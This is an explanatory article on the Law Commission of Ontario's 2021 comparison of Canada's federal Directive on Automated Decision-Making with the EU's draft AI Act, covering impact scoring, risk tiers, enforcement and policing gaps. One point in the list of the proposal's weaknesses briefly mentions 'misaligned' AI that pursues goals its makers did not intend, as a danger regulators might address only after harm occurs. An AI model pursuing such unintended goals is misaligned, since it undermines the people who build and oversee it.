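# The Law Commission of Ontario's comparison of European and Canadian AI regulation

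## Who wrote the comparison and what law existed in 2021

The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO), an independent law reform agency in Toronto, published *Comparing European and Canadian AI Regulation* in November 2021 with a research chair at the University of Ottawa. The report compares Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making (the Directive) with the draft Artificial Intelligence Act (the Commission's proposal), which the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, published on 21 April 2021. The Directive is a set of internal rules that federal departments follow when software makes, or helps an official make, a decision about a person. The Commission's proposal would bind companies as well as public bodies, and would ban some uses of AI.

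The European Commission's proposal prompted the LCO and the chair to ask how the two instruments compare, what the strengths and weaknesses of each are, and what Canadian policymakers could learn from the European approach. They considered the proposal perhaps the most comprehensive attempt anywhere to regulate AI, and it differed greatly from Canada's approach. Several Canadian governments, including Ontario's, were considering their own rules at the time but had not yet passed any.

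### The two institutions

The LCO is a law reform agency, which means it studies the law and recommends changes but cannot enact them. It is based at Osgoode Hall Law School at York University. The school, the university, the Law Foundation of Ontario and the Law Society of Ontario fund it. Many of its past reports are on subjects other than computing, such as defamation, class actions and small estates.

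The LCO's project on AI in the justice system covers criminal, civil and administrative matters. Its first issue paper, published in October 2020, looked at the United States, where courts had adopted algorithms that score how likely a defendant is to be arrested again or to miss a hearing. The tools had wide support at first as a remedy for racist decision-making. Within a few years, that support had collapsed over racial bias, poor data and secrecy (Thomas, Chochla and Lindsay, 2021, *Regulating AI*). This probably explains why the LCO kept returning to police and courts when it examined Canadian rules.

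Céline Castets-Renard, a professor in the University of Ottawa's civil law faculty, leads the other partner, the Research Chair on Accountable Artificial Intelligence in a Global Context. In 2021, her team included a data scientist, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, and two researchers, Anne-Sophie Hulin and Claire Boine. They studied the social inequalities that AI can produce and compared Canadian, European and American law.

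Both partners had discussed the European draft publicly for months before they wrote about it together. The week after the European Commission published it, Castets-Renard discussed what it might mean for Canada on the Law Bytes podcast. On 27 May she joined Nye Thomas, the LCO's executive director, and the law professor Teresa Scassa at the event *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

### The April 2021 issue paper

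The LCO had set out its own position in an issue paper, *Regulating AI*, on 14 April 2021, one week before the European Commission published its draft. Thomas wrote the paper with Erin Chochla, a student scholar, and Susie Lindsay, an LCO lawyer. It covers only AI in government.

Thomas and colleagues began their argument by noting that agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand already used algorithms to look for unemployment insurance fraud, to estimate the risk of child abuse, and to rank people for housing or health services. They cited a Stanford and New York University study of 142 major US federal departments and agencies, which found that 45% had experimented with AI or machine learning. They had no comparable figure for Canada, where no public body kept a central list of such systems and outsiders tended to learn of one through a freedom of information request,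 a press report or a procurement website.

The Directive covered part of the federal government. No province had an equivalent, and neither did the municipalities, police services and child welfare agencies that were likely to use these systems on people directly. Thomas and colleagues called this "an extraordinary gap in public accountability". Discussing the paper in Law360 Canada's *Report calls for proactive regulation to address government AI accountability gap* (2021), Thomas said that Canada had not yet developed the technology extensively and could therefore regulate before harm occurred. He also said that, without mandatory disclosure, nobody knew who was developing these systems or for what purpose. The second remark casts doubt on the first, since it is hard to be sure that there are few systems if nobody has to disclose them.

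Thomas and colleagues proposed a statute, with guidelines and best practices built around it. Voluntary ethics guidelines would not be enough on their own, they argued, because they are vague and not binding. Lawsuits would not be enough either, because courts deal with one case at a time and the problems are systemic. They wanted minimum requirements for every government system, whatever its risk, as well as public registers, compulsory impact assessments, independent oversight and real remedies for the people affected.

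The LCO had already concluded that Canada needed legislation before it had a European draft to read. Its November comparison tested that view against a concrete example of legislation from abroad.

### Two kinds of directive, and a regulation

The word "directive" has unrelated meanings in Canada and Europe, and a reader who confuses them will misjudge both sides of the comparison.

In Canada, the Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees how the federal government spends money and runs itself, and it issues directives to departments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) is based on section 7 of the Financial Administration Act and places its duties on the senior official in charge of each program. If that official ignores them, the Treasury Board may take any measure that the Act allows and that it finds appropriate.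 In *Administrative Law and the Governance of Automated Decision Making* (2021), which the LCO quoted, Scassa wrote that "Directives do not create actionable rights for individuals or organizations." So someone whose file went through a system that the department had never assessed could not sue the department for breaking the Directive.

Lawyers disagree about what to call such an instrument. *Accountable Automated Decision-making*, a 2023 post on the legal scholar's blog Administrative Law Matters, treats the Directive as soft law, non-binding and without sanctions. That is accurate for members of the public, but the text does provide consequences for civil servants. The LCO placed the Directive somewhere between a statute and a voluntary guideline, which seems the better description. According to the official text, the Directive took effect on 1 April 2019 and gave departments until 1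 April 2020 to comply. The LCO gave only the second date, as the day the Directive came into force.

In the European Union, a directive is a law that sets a result, and each member state writes its own legislation to achieve it. A regulation applies directly in every member state from a set date, with the same wording and no need for national legislation. The best-known example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. For AI, the European Commission chose a regulation, the form that leaves national governments the least discretion.

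In November 2021, though, that regulation was only a draft. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, both had to approve the same text before it became law. The LCO and the chair were therefore comparing an instrument of low legal rank that was already in force with one of the highest rank that was not yet binding and that either institution could still change.

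### Administrative decisions and procedural fairness

The Directive applies only to an "administrative decision". The Treasury Board defines this as any decision that an authorised official makes, under powers from an Act of Parliament or the Crown's prerogative, that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Approving or refusing an application for a federal disability benefit is an administrative decision, but drafting a research paper on disability policy is not, even if the paper later matters a great deal. The Government of Canada's 2024 *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives other examples: assessing a permit application, deciding whether a traveller may enter the country, and opening an investigation into someone's conduct.

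Canadian law requires procedural fairness in decisions like these. The man should know what counts against him and have a chance to answer it. The official must be unbiased and must often give reasons. The law requires more fairness when the stakes are higher, so a person who may lose refugee status is entitled to far more than a person who wants a minor permit.

The official, who has a hundred other files to get through, might refuse the man's benefit because a program scored his file as doubtful. If nobody can tell the man what went into the score, he has nothing to answer, and telling him that the score was low explains very little. Thomas used benefits decisions to make the same point to Law360 Canada, saying that people need to be able to challenge these systems fairly, so the rules have to include that protection.

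The courts require this kind of fairness independently of the Directive. A person who thinks a federal decision was unfair can ask the Federal Court to review it. Administrative Law Matters describes *Barre*, which the court decided in 2022, the year after the LCO's comparison. Two people had lost their refugee status after a minister submitted photo comparisons as evidence that they were Kenyans who had entered Canada on study permits. They objected that the comparisons probably came from facial recognition software, which is notoriously unreliable on Black women. The decision-maker dismissed the objection. The court quashed the decision, mainly because the decision-maker gave inadequate reasons for refusing to look into the software.

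But judicial review has limits. The court looks at the information that was before the decision-maker, which seldom includes how the software works. A successful challenge usually comes after the harm and helps only one applicant. These limits are the practical reason for setting rules before a department starts using a system.

### What else Canada had

The LCO regarded the Directive as the only comprehensive effort in Canada to regulate AI and automated decisions. There were also some privacy bills, a consultation and two declarations.

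The federal government had introduced Bill C-11, a reform of private-sector privacy law. It would have required organisations to tell people how their automated decision systems work, according to Mondaq's *Update for Canadian businesses on the regulation of AI*. Its drafters took their definition of such a system from the Directive, as Barry Sookman noted in *Using privacy laws to regulate automated decision making* (2021), so the Treasury Board's internal rules had some influence beyond the civil service. The bill died when Parliament dissolved for the September 2021 federal election, but the LCO and the chair, publishing in November, still listed it among the measures that could affect AI. Quebec's Bill 64 on data protection contained new provisions on automated decision-making.

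Ontario was at an earlier stage. On 5 May 2021 the province opened a consultation on a "Trustworthy AI" framework, which Torys' *The future of AI regulation in Canada* (2021) describes as starting with guidelines for the government's own use of AI. The province had also suggested a private-sector privacy law that would prohibit the use of children's data for AI, but neither the framework nor the law was binding in 2021.

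The Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI and the Toronto Declaration on equality in machine learning are statements of ethical principle. The LCO credited them to people in research and industry who hoped to inform later legislation. An organisation that signs one and then disregards it may be embarrassed but faces no legal penalty.

### Why federal policy reaches so little

Canada's constitution divides lawmaking power between the federal Parliament and the provincial legislatures. The provinces are responsible for hospitals, schools, municipalities and most police forces. The Treasury Board can instruct federal departments, but it has no authority over a hospital in Hamilton or the Toronto police, even when they buy risky software.

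The Directive covers approximately 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada. The LCO estimated that hundreds, if not thousands, of other public institutions could deploy AI with no dedicated rules. Some were already doing so. Thomas and colleagues listed confirmed use of facial recognition by police in Toronto, Calgary, Edmonton and Ottawa, and by five more regional forces in Ontario. A province could have closed the gap for its own institutions by passing a statute, but none had done so by 2021.

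Authority in the European Union is also divided, but in a way that helped the European Commission. The EU shares power over the internal market with its member states, and Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows it to harmonise national rules so that goods and services can move freely. The Commission could argue that 27 separate sets of AI rules would break up the market, which allowed it to propose one law for businesses and public authorities in every member state. This argument also made the draft a market law, concerned above all with what a company must do before it sells a product.

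### How the Commission reached its proposal

The European Commission took three years to get from a strategy to a draft law. It published its European AI strategy in 2018, under President Jean-Claude Juncker. A group of outside experts it had appointed, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019 and a self-assessment checklist for organisations in 2020. The checklist was optional, and organisations could pick the parts that suited them. Even so, the experts were already calling for a legal framework.

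Ursula von der Leyen's Commission took up that call. In February 2020 it published a White Paper setting out its policy plans and invited responses until June. The LCO recorded 1,250 contributions through the online survey, 84% of them from EU member states, plus 450 position papers. The Directive, by contrast, followed what the LCO called "limited public consultations". The Commission reported on the responses in November 2020 and published its draft regulation in April 2021, along with a proposal to update the safety rules for machinery that contains AI.

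## How the Canadian directive and the European proposal worked

The Directive and the European Commission's proposal both graded systems by risk and set stricter requirements for the riskier ones. A Canadian department answered a questionnaire about its own system and received a score that determined the grade, while the European proposal assigned grades through lists of uses, so a company could look up where its product belonged.

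### What the Directive covered

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2021 text of the Directive applied to any system, tool or statistical model that a department used to make or recommend an administrative decision about a client. This included any technology that assisted or replaced a human decision-maker's judgement, so the Directive covered a short set of fixed rules as well as a neural network.

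The scope had several limits:

- **Federal departments only.** The Auditor General, the Chief Electoral Officer, the Privacy Commissioner and four other officers of Parliament were exempt. Agencies and Crown corporations outside the core public service could adopt the rules by agreement.
- **External services only.** A tool that a department used purely to manage its own staff fell outside.
- **Systems in production only.** Departments could experiment in a test environment without following the Directive.
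- **No national security systems.**
- **Newer systems only.** The Directive applied to systems that a department developed or bought after 1 April 2020.

That last date was also the compliance deadline, which may be why the LCO mistook it for the day the Directive came into force.

### The Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Before a system went into production, the senior official in charge of the program had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire that determined the system's impact level. It had about 60 questions, according to both the LCO and OECD OPSI's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2019), an entry in a catalogue of public-sector tools. The OPSI entry listed a completion time of at least 35 minutes.

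Some questions measured risk. Were the clients especially vulnerable? Was the algorithm a trade secret, or hard to explain? Did it assist an official or replace one? Could the department reverse the effects of a decision? Other questions covered what the department had done about the risks, such as testing its data for bias, keeping an audit trail or letting staff override the system.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains how the answers became a score. It describes a version later than the 2021 tool, with 85 questions, 51 on risk and 34 on mitigation. The totals below come from this later version and may not match the 2021 tool, because the World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the tool's designers changed both the questions and the scoring over the years.

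The risk answers add up to a raw impact score, *R*, with a maximum of 126. Questions about data and about the effects of the decision supply 86 of those points. The mitigation answers add up to a separate score, *M*, with a maximum of 46. The final score is then:

- *R*, if *M* is below 80% of its maximum;
- 0.85 × *R*, if *M* is 80% of its maximum or more.

The final score, as a percentage of 126, gives the impact level. Level I runs from 0% to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV from 76% to 100%.

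A department therefore gets no credit for its precautions until it reaches the 80% mark, when it gets the full deduction. The deduction can lower a project by at most one level. A raw score of 58% falls to 49%, which moves the project from Level III to Level II, but a project with the highest possible raw score still ends up at 85%, in Level IV.

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, completed the form for software that sorts work permit applications made inside Canada, for example. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) gives a raw score of 52 and a mitigation score of 35. On the totals above, 80% of the mitigation maximum is 36.8, so the project narrowly missed the deduction. Its score was 52 out of 126, or 41%, which is Level II. The deduction would have lowered it to 35%, also Level II.

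Under the later version, a department that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious when the question is about precautions, but when it is about risk, it makes a system look safer the less its owners know about it.

### Duties that rose with the impact level

The impact level determined which safeguards the department had to provide. The table combines the 2021 duties with the score bands from the later version of the tool.

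| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Score** | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| **Expected impact** | Little or none; brief and reversible | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | High; ongoing and hard to reverse | Very high; permanent |
| **Notice to clients** | None | Plain-language notice in every service channel | As Level II, plus published documentation on how the system works | As Level III |
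| **Explanation** | General, for common results | With each refusal | With each refusal | With each refusal |
| **Peer review** | None | One expert, or publication in a journal | As Level II | Two experts, or publication in a journal |
| **Human involvement** | Optional | Optional | A person makes the final decision | As Level III |
| **Approval to operate** | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

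The Directive required notice only "as prescribed in Appendix C", which required none at Level I. The LCO, however, wrote that departments had to give notice on their websites at every impact level. Someone whose application went through a Level I system might never have known about the system unless they found the published assessment.

The step from Level II to Level III made the most difference to applicants. Software could refuse an application at Level II without an official reviewing it, but at Level III a person had to make the final decision, and the process had to include specific points where people could intervene.

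At Levels II and III, the peer reviewer could be a professor, a government expert or a contractor with a related specialisation. The LCO observed that this allowed independent review but did not guarantee it.

Other duties applied at every level. The department had to test its data for unintended bias before launch, monitor results afterwards and consult its lawyers from the concept stage. It had to tell clients how they could challenge a decision, and publish information on how well the system worked. If the department bought proprietary software, the government had to keep the right to inspect and test it, and to let outside auditors do the same. The department also had to release any custom source code the government owned, with exceptions for secrecy.

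### Who checked the departments

Departments mostly checked their own compliance. The official responsible for a program completed the assessment, carried out the resulting duties, published the results and updated them if the system's functions or scope changed. The Chief Information Officer of Canada, an official at the Treasury Board Secretariat, maintained the questionnaire and could grant exceptions. Only Level IV systems needed outside approval, from the Treasury Board, before they could operate.

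The Directive contained no fines, only internal measures against a department or an official.

IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a written answer to a member of Parliament, gives some idea of how this worked in practice. IRCC had published seven assessments, all at Level II, more than any other federal body. Nobody had found the department or any of its employees in breach. The systems were fairly similar, so the identical grades may be right. But IRCC had answered all seven questionnaires itself, and with so little outside checking, the lack of any finding of breach is weak evidence of compliance.

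### Whom the Commission's proposal covered

The European Commission's proposal defined an AI system as software that pursues goals set by people, produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations, decisions or content, and uses at least one technique listed in Annex I. The list included machine learning, systems based on logic or expert knowledge, and statistical methods. The LCO welcomed this breadth because public administrations more often use the simpler methods, which can also discriminate. Governments were still arguing over the wording in autumn 2021. Italy warned, in comments included in a November document of the Council of the European Union, that a definition based on software might miss AI that exists purely as hardware.

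Most duties fell on the provider, the company or public body that developed a system, or had one developed, and put it on the market or into service under its own name. Users, meaning organisations that operated a system in their work, had fewer duties. A user that changed a high-risk system's purpose or substantially modified it legally became its provider, with all of a provider's duties.

Under Article 2, the rules applied to users in the EU and to providers anywhere who sold into it. They also applied to foreign providers and users if someone used the system's output in the EU. A Toronto company that screened job applicants for a firm in Lyon would have had to comply, even if its software ran only in Canada.

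The draft exempted systems made or used exclusively for military purposes. It also left most AI in cars, aircraft and trains to existing transport safety laws. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, future rules under those laws would have to take the new AI requirements into account.

### Four tiers of risk

**Unacceptable risk.** Article 5 banned four practices:

- manipulating people's behaviour to get around their free will, for example with a talking toy that encourages a child to do something dangerous;
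- exploiting the vulnerabilities of a group, due to age or disability, to manipulate its members' behaviour;
- social scoring by public authorities;
- "real-time" remote biometric identification by police in publicly accessible places, which in practice mostly means live facial recognition.

The police ban had three exceptions. Officers could use live recognition to search for particular victims of crime, including missing children; to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and to find or prosecute a suspect in a serious crime, for which the draft relied on a list of 32 offences that included fraud and corruption. A court or another independent body had to authorise the use, with limits on duration, area and the databases searched. The ban did not cover identifying people later from recorded footage, which the draft treated as high-risk and therefore allowed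 under conditions.

Under the European proposal, an AI system could be classed as high-risk by two routes. The Annex II route applied to AI that was itself a product, or a safety component of one, covered by existing EU safety laws on goods such as toys, machinery and medical devices. It applied only if those laws required an outside body to assess the product.

The Annex III route depended on what people used the system for. Annex III listed particular uses in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The LCO's summary of Annex III leaves out biometric identification and includes safety components of products, which belong to the Annex II route. A later page of the report correctly lists biometric identification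 under Annex III.

For limited-risk systems, the European proposal required only transparency. People had to be told when they were dealing with a chatbot, or when a system was reading their emotions or using their biometric data to categorize them. Anyone who published a realistic fake image, recording or video had to label it. These duties also applied to high-risk systems of the same kinds, so the tiers overlapped.

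The European proposal classed all other AI uses, from spam filters to video games, as minimal risk and placed no new obligations on them. The European Commission expected most AI to fall into this category and encouraged voluntary codes of conduct.

### Conformity assessment, step by step

A provider could not sell a high-risk system, or put it into service, until it had passed a conformity assessment. The first step was to build the system to the requirements of Articles 9 to 15:

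- **Article 9:** a risk management process that continues for the system's whole life.
- **Article 10:** data that is relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. Providers could process sensitive information, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.
- **Article 11:** technical documentation, which the provider writes before the sale and keeps up to date.
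- **Article 12:** automatic logs of what the system does.
- **Article 13:** instructions that let users interpret the output properly.
- **Article 14:** oversight by people who can stop the system and who understand the temptation to trust it too much.
- **Article 15:** accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The provider also needed a quality management system, meaning written procedures for keeping all of this in order.

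Next came the assessment itself, which took one of two forms. Under Annex VI, the provider checked its own procedures and documentation. Under Annex VII, a notified body examined them. Article 43 determined which form applied:

- For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider assessed itself.
- For biometric identification, the provider could choose either form if it had followed EU-recognised technical standards or specifications that covered the requirements. If it had not, it needed a notified body. For police systems, a public supervisory authority took the notified body's place.
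- For products under Annex II, the outside assessment that product law already required would cover the AI requirements too.

Under the European proposal, most systems classed as high-risk because of their use, including those that score students, job applicants and suspects, could reach the market without prior outside review.

After a successful assessment, the provider signed a declaration of conformity and attached the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods in Europe. Providers of most Annex III systems also had to register them in a public EU database. They then had to monitor how the system performed and report serious incidents. A substantial modification required a new assessment.

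### Supervision and fines

Each member state would appoint authorities to supervise the market, and a new European Artificial Intelligence Board would advise the Commission and help the national authorities work together. The draft set three maximum fines:

- €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover, for a prohibited practice or a breach of the data rules in Article 10;
- €20 million or 4%, for breaking any other requirement;
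- €10 million or 2%, for giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

For companies, the maximum fine was the fixed sum or the percentage of turnover, whichever was higher. In all three cases the percentage was higher once turnover passed €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €600 million for a prohibited practice. The LCO noted that these maximums were higher than those in the GDPR. Article 71 let each member state decide whether and to what extent to fine its own public authorities.

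### A visa-sorting system under both sets of rules

IRCC began using analytics on visitor visas in 2018, with a pilot for online applications from China (described in its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*). Nalbandian (2021), in *Using Machine Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, counted three such systems by 2020. In January 2022, two months after the LCO published its comparison, IRCC extended the approach to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada.

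The software picks out routine applications, such as those from certain people whom Canada has approved in the past ten years, and can find these applicants eligible. An officer then checks whether anything makes the person inadmissible and makes the final decision. The software sorts the remaining files by complexity and passes them to officers. According to IRCC (2022), the software never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal, and it made assessing routine files 87% faster.

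In Canada, the software falls within the Directive because it helps a federal department make administrative decisions about clients. Earlier versions predated the April 2020 cut-off, but IRCC completed an assessment anyway and published it on 21 January 2022. The result was Level II, so IRCC had to give applicants plain-language notice, explain each refusal, document the system for its staff and obtain one peer review. IRCC also kept an officer in charge of the final decision, which Level II did not require.

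The peer review that accompanies IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) is less reassuring. The National Research Council, a federal research agency, wrote it in 2018, before the Directive existed. According to the entry, the review does not cover everything the Directive deals with.

In the EU, the same software would have been high-risk automatically, with no score to calculate, because Annex III's migration heading included systems that help authorities examine visa applications and decide whether applicants are eligible. If a ministry had built the software in-house, the ministry would have been both provider and user. It would have had to keep logs, train officers to question the software's suggestions, and show that its data represented the people who apply. It would then have assessed its own compliance under Annex VI, without a notified body.

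In Canada, the applicant would learn that software had handled her file and would receive an explanation if the officer refused her. The European Commission's proposal gave her neither. Article 13 required information to go to the software's user, here the ministry, and the draft provided for appeals only against decisions by notified bodies. If the ministry had trained the software on unrepresentative data, a supervisory authority could have intervened and, if national law allowed it, fined the ministry. In Canada, the same failure would have been a matter between IRCC and the Treasury Board, unless she challenged her own refusal in the Federal Court.

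## What the report concluded about gaps in Canadian law

The LCO and the chair concluded that Canada had no dedicated rules for some of the most dangerous uses of AI, above all in policing and criminal justice, and that governments urgently needed to fix this. They admired the Directive within its narrow scope and found eight weaknesses in the European Commission's proposal. But the proposal listed in advance which uses of AI were banned and which were high-risk, and Canada had nothing comparable.

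### The verdict on the Directive

The LCO put comprehensiveness first among the Directive's strengths. The Directive dealt with risk assessment, disclosure, bias, oversight and ways to challenge a decision in one document, and it set some minimum duties for every system it covered, however low the risk. Because the Treasury Board wrote it for government alone, it could address issues that companies do not face, such as an official's duty to give reasons. The LCO also approved of the Directive putting people's rights ahead of the AI industry's growth.

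The LCO was a little too generous in its praise for disclosure, since it wrongly believed that departments had to give notice at Level I. But the duty to publish every assessment was valuable. Karanicolas (2020), in *To Err is Human, to Audit Divine*, observed that governments had been adopting these systems quietly, and that the lack of transparency made their wider effects hard to judge.

Teresa Scassa, whose *Administrative Law and the Governance of Automated Decision Making* the LCO relied on throughout, called the Directive an example of "procedural fairness by design". Courts normally deal with unfairness after someone has suffered it, but departments complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before launch, and it includes a question about whether the system can produce reasons for its decisions. If it can't, the department can still change the software.

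Apart from the lack of enforceable rights, Scassa mainly criticized the Directive's use of the word "decision". Governments make many choices that affect people without formally deciding anything about them. For example, a department might use software to choose the regions where it advertises a benefit. The department refuses nobody, but people in other regions may never apply, and the Directive does not require an assessment of the software.

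She also objected to excluding tools that departments used internally. According to The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust*, a draft federal review cited her work and warned that the Directive's narrow scope could damage public trust. The Government of Canada has since extended the Directive to decisions about federal employees.

The LCO itself identified four weaknesses in the Directive. It did not apply to provinces, municipalities, most police services or companies. It did not cover criminal justice. It did not name any prohibited or automatically high-risk systems. It was also not legislation. The LCO considered legislation necessary so that legislators and the public could examine any changes to the rules and governments would be legally accountable for following them.

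In April 2021, the LCO proposed roughly this approach: a statute would set out the basic duties and leave the technical detail to regulations. That would answer most of the objection in Administrative Law Matters that statutes are static and therefore a poor fit for technology that keeps changing. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat planned to review the Directive every six months, a pace that few legislatures could match. But the government could also easily weaken the Directive, and critics could not take a department to court for breaking it.

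The comparison is inconsistent about how binding the Directive was. Its conclusions first cite the Directive as evidence that governments need "binding government directives" rather than ethical guidelines, but two pages later they class it among Canada's "non-mandatory" norms. The first description is more accurate for civil servants, who had to follow it.

### The verdict on the Commission's proposal

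The LCO and the chair credited the proposal with seven strengths. As the first law on this scale, it would influence other countries, and the European market was too important for the big AI companies to abandon. It imposed conditions before sale, much as governments do for drugs. It graded systems by their risk, although its annexes still sorted them largely by sector. It covered both public bodies and companies in a single law. It offered help to small firms and "regulatory sandboxes", which let companies try out new systems under a regulator's supervision. It dealt with manipulation and deepfakes, and its fines were large enough for companies to take seriously.

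They then listed eight weaknesses:

1. The proposal was mainly about putting products on the market, and fundamental rights had little place in it. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights appeared in four recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help judges interpret a law but are not binding, and in only one article.
2. It banned only four practices and defined each of them narrowly. Public authorities could not use social scoring, for example, but companies could.
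3. The ban on live facial recognition had too broad an exception for finding suspects. The LCO accepted the exceptions for finding victims and preventing imminent threats, but not one that extended to crimes such as fraud.
4. The lists of high-risk systems were restrictive. In education, Annex III covered only admissions and the assessment of students, so software that recommends which pupils to discipline was not on it. The European Commission could add uses later. The LCO thought it could also add whole new areas, but Article 7 confined additions to the existing eight, which makes this weakness worse.
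5. Providers had few duties after a sale, and the proposal contained no liability rules for people whom a system harmed. The LCO wanted it to refer to the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, which also needed updating.
6. Supervision was extremely complex. It depended on several kinds of national authority and a European board, most of which did not exist yet.
7. The proposal reacted to harms that researchers had already documented. The LCO expected the European Commission to add newer dangers, such as general AI or "misaligned" AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, only after something had gone wrong.
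8. The rules would not apply until 24 months after the law entered into force.

Some of these objections amount to saying that Europe's lists were too short. They do little to weaken the case for a Canadian list, because Canada had none. The missing liability rules matter more to a Canadian reader, since a legislature that copied the proposal would have left them out too.

### A city police force adopts facial recognition

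Several Canadian police forces had used facial recognition by 2021. A city police force in Ontario might, for example, buy software that compares faces on street cameras with a database of arrest photographs.

The Directive does not apply because the force is not a federal institution. The LCO identified two problems that would remain even if it were. The Directive covers administrative decisions, and the LCO thought this probably excluded systems used in criminal investigations and trials. Even if the Directive covered those systems, it would not ban facial recognition or automatically place it at a high impact level.

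The police force would still have to comply with privacy law and the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects people against unreasonable searches. But no dedicated AI law would require it to test the software for bias, publish an assessment or get approval before using it. A defendant might be able to challenge the evidence at trial, but people the cameras scanned and the police never charged would probably not know they had been scanned.

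Under the European Commission's proposal, police in Lyon could not scan a street live unless one of the three exceptions applied and a court or another independent body authorised the search. They could run the same software on a recording from the day before, because the draft treated that use as high-risk rather than prohibited. The software's provider would first have had to show that its data, accuracy and human oversight met the requirements.

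The draft uses the term "remote biometric identification" and never "facial recognition". The term means identifying people at a distance by comparing their biometric data with a database, without knowing beforehand whether they will be present. According to the LCO, the European Commission had considered stricter rules earlier, but member states pressed strongly for police to be able to use the technology. As a result, the draft has different rules for live and later identification.

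Besides cameras, the draft's law enforcement list included software that predicts who will reoffend, assesses the reliability of evidence or searches large databases for hidden patterns of crime. The LCO wrote that the European lists "crystalize an emerging international standard". That claim was premature in November 2021, when the lists were part of one draft that no legislature had passed. Still, the lists did show how much Canadian governments had left unaddressed.

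The LCO was less careful about the gap in federal rules, and was inconsistent about whether the Directive covers criminal justice. In an endnote, it says that the Directive could apply to some policing by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force, and to some decisions by Canada's prison service and parole board. In the main text, it says when discussing policing that the Directive "may not apply" to criminal justice, but states without qualification in its account of the Directive's scope, its list of weaknesses and its conclusions that the Directive does not cover criminal justice systems.

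The endnote seems right. A parole decision fits the Treasury Board's definition of an administrative decision quite well, since officials make it under an Act of Parliament and it affects a prisoner's liberty. Software that scored prisoners for parole might therefore have needed an assessment. This doesn't affect the city force, though, and local and provincial police were the larger part of the problem.

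### The seven baseline elements

The LCO and the chair named seven "baseline" elements of thoughtful AI regulation and presented them as an emerging standard for other Canadian governments. They wrote that both instruments addressed many of the same issues, but their descriptions show that the instruments covered some of the seven elements poorly.

| Element | The Directive | The Commission's proposal |
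|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure of AI use and risks** | Published assessments; notice from Level II | Public database for most Annex III systems; notice to people for a few kinds of system, such as chatbots |
| **Risk criteria and mitigation of harm** | Questionnaire and graded duties | Lists of uses and continuous risk management |
| **Impact assessment** | Required for every system covered | Conformity assessment for high-risk systems, with no separate study of their effects on people |
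| **Public identification of high-risk systems** | No list; each system gets its own score | Yes, with some outright bans |
| **Recognition and mitigation of bias** | Testing before launch | Data requirements and human oversight for high-risk systems |
| **Remedies** | Information about existing ways to challenge a decision | Almost nothing for affected people |
| **External oversight** | Possible, but reviewers may be government employees | National authorities, though most high-risk providers assess themselves first |

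Risk criteria and bias are the only issues that both the European and Canadian rules address convincingly. Even on bias, the LCO noted that the Canadian Directive did not expressly require systems to comply with the Charter or human rights legislation. Those laws bind federal departments anyway, so the omission mattered mainly because the Directive would not remind officials of them.

The LCO listed a "commitment to remedies" as one of the Directive's strengths, but it is the weakest of them. As the LCO also noted, the Directive created no legal right to a remedy. It only required departments to tell people about options they already had, such as an appeal. The European proposal's only right of appeal was against decisions by notified bodies, which would not help someone who had lost a job or a benefit.

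The LCO had already asked for most of the seven elements in its April 2021 issue paper, so the list reflects its earlier thinking at least as much as the comparison. It is a sensible checklist for a new law but weak evidence that Canada and Europe independently arrived at the same standard.

### One law or two

The LCO and the chair also concluded that "Public and Private Sector AI Regulation Must Be Different." They gave the example of the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which includes many questions that do not apply to companies. One question is whether a system's records will identify the legislation that authorises a decision, but a bank that refuses a loan has no such legislation to cite.

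The report counted a single law for the public and private sectors among the European proposal's strengths, though with some hesitation, and allowed that the two sectors might eventually need different rules. It favoured one law because Canadian public bodies and companies increasingly work together and share data, which makes separate laws hard to enforce. For example, if a company trains the software that a city police force uses to identify people, either could be at fault when the software identifies the wrong person.

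The two views are compatible if one law can give public bodies and companies different duties. The proposal did this to a limited extent, for example by letting each member state decide whether to fine its public authorities. But the LCO and the chair called for a "dedicated framework" for the private sector, which sounds like a separate law. They also described the proposal as largely a private-sector measure, although Annex III covered visas, public benefits, policing and the courts. Perhaps the two institutions never fully settled the question.

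Canada could not simply have copied the European proposal, because the federal Parliament would have had trouble passing one law that covered everything in it. The LCO noted that consumer law is a provincial responsibility in Canada, while the EU shares that power with its member states.

### Would Europe set the standard again?

After the EU adopted the GDPR, other countries wrote similar privacy laws and many companies outside Europe changed how they handled data. The LCO and the chair doubted that the AI proposal would have the same effect, at least on Canadian law. They wrote that legislation depends on "culture, context, and political will" and that Canada is sensitive to American as well as European influence. The United States had chosen at that point to apply its existing consumer and credit laws to AI rather than write new ones. They thought Canada might not want to go as far as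 Europe, or might want to do things differently.

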